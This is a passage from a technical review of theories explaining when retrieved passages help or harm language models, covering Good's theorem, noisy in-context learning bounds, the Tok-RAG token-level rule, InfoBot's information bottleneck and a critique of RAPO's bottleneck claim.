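The average reward with the search is 0.80. If passages were right only 55% of the time, a passage supporting B would lower the probability of A only to 0.55. The reasoner would then answer A regardless of the passage and earn 0.60, while a reader who always repeated the passage would earn 0.55. This loss is a small case of distraction, because the reader gave too much weight to a passage that carried some information.

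To prove the result for two states and two actions, let p be the probability of A before the search and pₑ its probability after passage e. Under Bayes' rule, the values of pₑ average out to p. The reasoner's chance of being right after the passage is the larger of pₑ and 1 − pₑ, so its average can't be below p or below 1 − p:

Σₑ P(e) max(pₑ, 1 − pₑ) ≥ max(p, 1 − p)

The same argument works for any number of states and actions, because the reasoner can always take the action it would have chosen anyway.

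Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Language models break several of its assumptions:

- The evidence is free. Searches cost money, and retrieved text fills the context.
- The reasoner updates by Bayes' rule. The Search-R1 agent that guessed Sam Peckinpah searched for his name and took the resulting page as support. The search engine would probably have returned that page whether or not he directed the film, so it should hardly have changed the agent's mind.
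- The reasoner judges its sources correctly. Good's guarantee concerns what the reasoner expects. If it believes that passages are right 80% of the time and they are right 20% of the time, it expects 0.80 and gets 0.20.
- Looking at the evidence changes only the reasoner's beliefs. A hidden instruction or a long irrelevant passage can change how a model behaves without telling it anything about the answer.

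False documents can therefore mislead even a perfect reasoner that trusts them too much. A perfect reasoner would ignore an irrelevant document, such as a random page, because it is equally likely to turn up whichever answer is right. Yet random documents lowered every model's average score in NoisyBench.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a 2026 conference paper, splits a model's prediction error into a "Bayes gap", the distance from the best possible predictor, and a posterior variance, the uncertainty that even this predictor would have. Extra information can't raise the posterior variance on average, which is Good's result for squared error. So if retrieval makes predictions worse on average, the Bayes gap must have grown.

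### Retrieved passages as noisy examples

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how retrieval affects a reader with a specific weakness. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The paper treats each retrieved passage as another example, similar to the question but with a less reliable answer.

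Their questions are lists of d numbers, x, and the right answer is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, y = x·β + ε. The prompt holds m ordinary examples drawn at random and n retrieved ones that lie close to the question. The noise has variance σ² in ordinary answers and σᵣ² in retrieved ones. The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, trained only on prompts of ordinary examples. If the retrieved examples are close to the question and equally noisy, the expected squared error is at most, up to constant factors,

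σ² + σ²dm/(m + n)² + σᵣ²d²n/(m + n)² + ‖β‖² [d/m + d²(n/(m + n))²]

The first term is noise that no model could remove. The next two come from noise in the examples and shrink as n grows. The last bracket is bias, or systematic error, and its final part grows with the share of the prompt that came from retrieval. With many retrieved examples, the bound levels off near d²‖β‖² instead of falling to the noise level.

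The ceiling appears even if every retrieved answer is correct. Roughly, the layer multiplies each example's answer by its similarity to the question, adds up the results and divides by the number of examples. An ordinary example contributes the right answer once on average, while an exact copy of the question contributes it about d times, because the question's similarity to itself is about d. With d = 10, 20 ordinary examples and 20 exact copies, the prediction is (20 × 1 + 20 × 10)/40 = 5.5 times the right answer. The layer can't read the answer off a copy, as an ideal reasoner would, because training fixed its weights for examples spread evenly in all directions.

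The best number of retrieved examples is then of the order of

(d‖β‖² + σ² − dσᵣ²) / (d‖β‖²)

This number doesn't grow with m, and it falls as retrieved answers become noisier. When the noise is small compared with ‖β‖², the expression is close to 1. Because the expression leaves out a constant factor, it suggests fetching a few passages but doesn't give an exact number. The gain over using no retrieved examples is at most of order 1/m², so it shrinks quickly as the prompt includes more ordinary examples.

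An earlier theory, from *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024), predicts a greater benefit from retrieval. In its model, examples whose cosine similarity to the question is at least α act like a sample α²d + 1 times as large. With d = 20 and α = 0.5, ten similar examples would act like 60. The two theories seem to differ mainly because this model's weights are optimized for prompts of similar examples, so it learns to scale them correctly. If so, the theories together predict ExpRAG's finding that a model gains more from retrieved material if it was also trained with such material in its context.

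Guo and colleagues also model retrieval quality as declining with rank. If the variance of the retrieved examples' distance from the question grows as a power of rank, i^q, and the noise grows in proportion, the bound on the noise error grows without limit when q is above ½, and the bound on the bias does so for any q above zero. In another version, each result has either small or large noise, and distant results are more likely to have large noise. The noise error in this version grows without limit only when q is above 1. *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (2026) extends this analysis to fine-tuning.

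To check the theory, Guo and colleagues tested two older retrieval models, ATLAS and RAVEN, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with up to 40 items per question. Adding solved questions retrieved from the training set raised accuracy up to roughly 20 items on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA, then lowered it. Adding Wikipedia passages raised accuracy more slowly but kept raising it. Retrieved material also led to higher accuracy than the same number of randomly chosen examples.

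These results fit the theory only loosely. Guo and colleagues inferred from the accuracy curves that noise was uniform for Wikipedia passages and rising for later training questions, without measuring the noise or how it changed with distance, so the theory could have explained either outcome. The bound also doesn't cover the tests of retrieval alone, because it divides by m and those tests used no ordinary examples (m = 0).

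### Benefit and detriment for each token

The linear theory treats an answer as one number. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead ask whether retrieval improves each token a model writes. They assume that a language model behaves as if it infers a hidden concept z, such as a topic, from the text so far and uses z to predict the next token. The retrieved passages share a concept z*. They also assume that certain probabilities stay away from zero and that the break between passages is a clear signal, so that the passages can be treated as roughly independent.

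The prediction is then a mixture of what z* implies and what the model's other concepts imply. The theory measures differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as Q becomes a poorer description of P. If p_R is the distribution of the retrieved text, n passages multiply the weight of another concept z, relative to z*, by about

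exp(−n [KL(p_R‖p(·|z)) − KL(p_R‖p(·|z*))])

Xu and colleagues call the first divergence the benefit, because it measures how much the passages contain that the model would not have predicted. They call the second the detriment and interpret it as the model's resistance to text that contradicts its knowledge. If the benefit is 1.5 and the detriment 0.5, one passage reduces the other concept's weight to 37% of its earlier value, and three reduce it to 5%.

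This is Bayes' rule in another form, and it shows how strongly the passages pull the model toward their own concept, but not whether they pull it toward the truth. Xu and colleagues justify the word "benefit" by assuming that the retrieved text is perfect, so that a large difference from the model's expectations means a large correction, but a coherent false page can produce the same numbers.

Since nobody can compute these divergences directly, the theory looks for a sign of them in the model's predictions. Let D be the distance between the model's prediction with retrieval and the distribution of the retrieved text, and let Φ be the part of the prediction that comes from the model's other concepts. The main inequality is

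‖Φ‖ − √(2 × detriment) ≤ D ≤ ‖Φ‖ + √(2 × detriment)

In words, the prediction differs from the retrieved text by about as much as the model's own knowledge contributes, within a margin set by the detriment. Xu and colleagues derive from this that the benefit exceeds the detriment when D is smaller than M, the distance between the predictions with and without retrieval.

The step from the inequality to the rule is weak. According to the proof, both bounds on D fall as benefit minus detriment rises. But the lower bound, in its simplified form, is exp(detriment − benefit) − √(2 × detriment), which can rise instead. With the benefit fixed at 1, reducing the detriment from 0.5 to 0.1 raises benefit minus detriment from 0.5 to 0.9, and the lower bound rises from −0.39 to −0.04. The proof also shows that D equals M when benefit and detriment are equal, but the rule requires the converse, that benefit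 and detriment are equal when D equals M.

The rule may still be useful in practice. Xu and colleagues used it to build Tok-RAG, which runs the same model with and without the retrieved passages. When the two runs choose different tokens, Tok-RAG keeps the token from the run with retrieval if that run's prediction is closer to the passages than to the model's unaided prediction. It estimates the passages' distribution from the model's attention in a deep layer and measures closeness with word embeddings.

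They tested the rule with OPT-6.7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on four datasets, using only tokens that exactly one of the two versions predicted correctly. Its AUC, the measure used earlier for Search-G1's classifiers, ranged from 57.9% to 81.9%, where 50% is chance. The rule beat the best alternative, usually checking whether repeated answers agreed, by 0.3 to 6.9 points.

Tok-RAG also made Llama-2-7B's answers more accurate. On TriviaQA, when every passage was a hard negative, it scored 53.5% and ordinary retrieval scored 43.8%. When no passage was a hard negative, the scores were 85.7% and 81.9%. The main comparison omits the model's score without retrieval, so it doesn't show whether Tok-RAG removed the harm from retrieval or only reduced it. Tok-RAG used about 37% more GPU memory and 15% more time than ordinary retrieval.

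The rule doesn't account for whether the retrieved page is true. In the test with altered search results, a false page led a model to switch from Laika to Albert II. The rule would count this switch as a benefit, because the new prediction is close to the page and far from the model's unaided answer.

### Charging an agent for being influenced

Unlike the token-level rule, training can use a reward that depends on the right answer. An information bottleneck in reinforcement learning penalizes the agent whenever outside information changes its behavior, so training keeps only the changes that earn enough reward to offset the penalty.

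Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, applied this to agents that receive a goal, such as the location of a target in a maze. The agent maximizes

average reward − β × I(A; G | S)

where S is its situation, A its action, G the goal and β the price of information. The last factor is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the goal once the situation is known. *Retrieval-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* extended the approach to retrieved experience (2022), so that G became the information an agent retrieved.

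To see what the penalty does, let π(a|s,g) be the probability of action a in situation s after reading text g. The agent's default policy averages over the texts it might have read:

π₀(a|s) = Σ_g p(g|s) π(a|s,g)

Mutual information compares how often an action and a text occur together, p(g|s)π(a|s,g), with how often they would if they were unrelated, p(g|s)π₀(a|s). The factor p(g|s) cancels in the ratio, which leaves

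I(A; G | S) = average of log [π(a|s,g) / π₀(a|s)] = average of KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ π₀(·|s))

The penalty is therefore the average divergence between what the agent does after reading the text and what it does by default.

Suppose an agent can either search again or answer. Half the retrieved texts favor searching and half favor answering, and the agent follows the text 90% of the time. Its default policy is 50–50, so the divergence from that policy is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.37. At β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.07. If the texts favor the better action 90% of the time, following them this often raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.82, a gain much larger than the penalty. If they favor the better action only half the time, the reward stays at 0.50 and the agent does better to ignore them.

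For texts that are right with probability ρ, the best rate of following them is 1/(1 + exp(−(2ρ − 1)/β)). At β = 0.2, that is 50% for useless texts, which are right half the time, 73% for texts that are right 60% of the time, and 98% for texts that are right 90% of the time. Good's ideal reasoner would always follow a text that is right 60% of the time. The bottleneck loses some of the value of weak evidence but protects against noise.

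Averaging over every possible goal is difficult, so InfoBot passes the goal through an encoder that produces a summary Z, and penalizes the information Z contains about the goal. This is always at least as great as the information the action contains about the goal. On simple maze tasks, an agent trained on two rooms solved mazes of ten small rooms almost perfectly, while an ordinary agent solved fewer than half. This is good evidence that the penalty can help an agent generalize, but the agent was given a correct goal, whereas retrieved documents may be unreliable.

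### Whether RAPO contains an information bottleneck

In an appendix to RAPO, Zhang and colleagues claim that its training introduces an implicit information bottleneck that "provably enhances generalization". They use InfoBot's objective and encoder but replace the goal with a reasoning step retrieved from the other agent. The derivation describes an objective with a bottleneck penalty, which RAPO's actual training objective lacks.

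The KL divergence in the training objective is GRPO's usual penalty on drift from a reference copy of the model. It differs from the bottleneck divergence in the appendix, which would compare the same model's behavior with and without the retrieved step. Zhang and colleagues set the GRPO penalty's coefficient to zero in the mathematics and factual-question experiments. The training procedure has no encoder and never computes a default policy.

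RAPO's retrieval reward can't replace the bottleneck's penalty, because the reward measures the change in entropy. Suppose an agent would search with probability 0.9 by default, and an inserted step lowers this to 0.1. The two distributions have the same entropy, so the change in entropy is zero, but the divergence is 1.76. If an inserted step instead moves the agent from 50–50 to 97–3, entropy falls sharply. RAPO then gives extra weight to a correct rollout, whereas the bottleneck would penalize the change.

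A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because half of RAPO's rollouts contain no inserted steps, which may teach the agent not to depend on them. Researchers could test this by measuring how much the agent's next-action probabilities differ with and without an inserted step over the course of training. Zhang and colleagues report no such measurement. A strong penalty might work against RAPO's purpose, since the inserted steps are meant to make the agent try things it would not otherwise do.

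### Findings the theories predict and miss

The noisy-example theory predicts that accuracy can peak at a moderate number of passages, as it did for Search-R1. It explains the effect of hard negatives less well. When its noise varies, the theory assumes that passages closer to the question are more reliable, but in most of the planted-text experiments, the useless passages closest to the question did the most damage. The token-level theory explains this better, since a coherent passage on the right subject can strongly influence a model's output even if the passage is wrong.

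Cuconasu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how close the correct passage was to the question. The linear model can't reproduce this because it sums its examples, so their order has no effect. None of the theories predicts the team's other finding, that adding random passages sometimes raised accuracy. Most of that gain came from fewer malformed outputs, which the theories don't model.

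The success of random steps in RAPO is also unexplained. An information bottleneck would train an agent to ignore steps that don't increase its reward, so it could explain why random steps do no harm, but not why they improve on GRPO. A theory of that improvement would have to describe how varied rollouts change what the agent learns.

The largest omission is the search itself. The two theories of retrieval-augmented generation take the retrieved text as given, whereas an agent's queries determine what it reads next. The theories therefore do not cover the retrieval gaps that were so common in the recorded searches. Good's framework could in principle treat the choice of query as another decision, but the agent would need to know how likely each query is to return each possible result.
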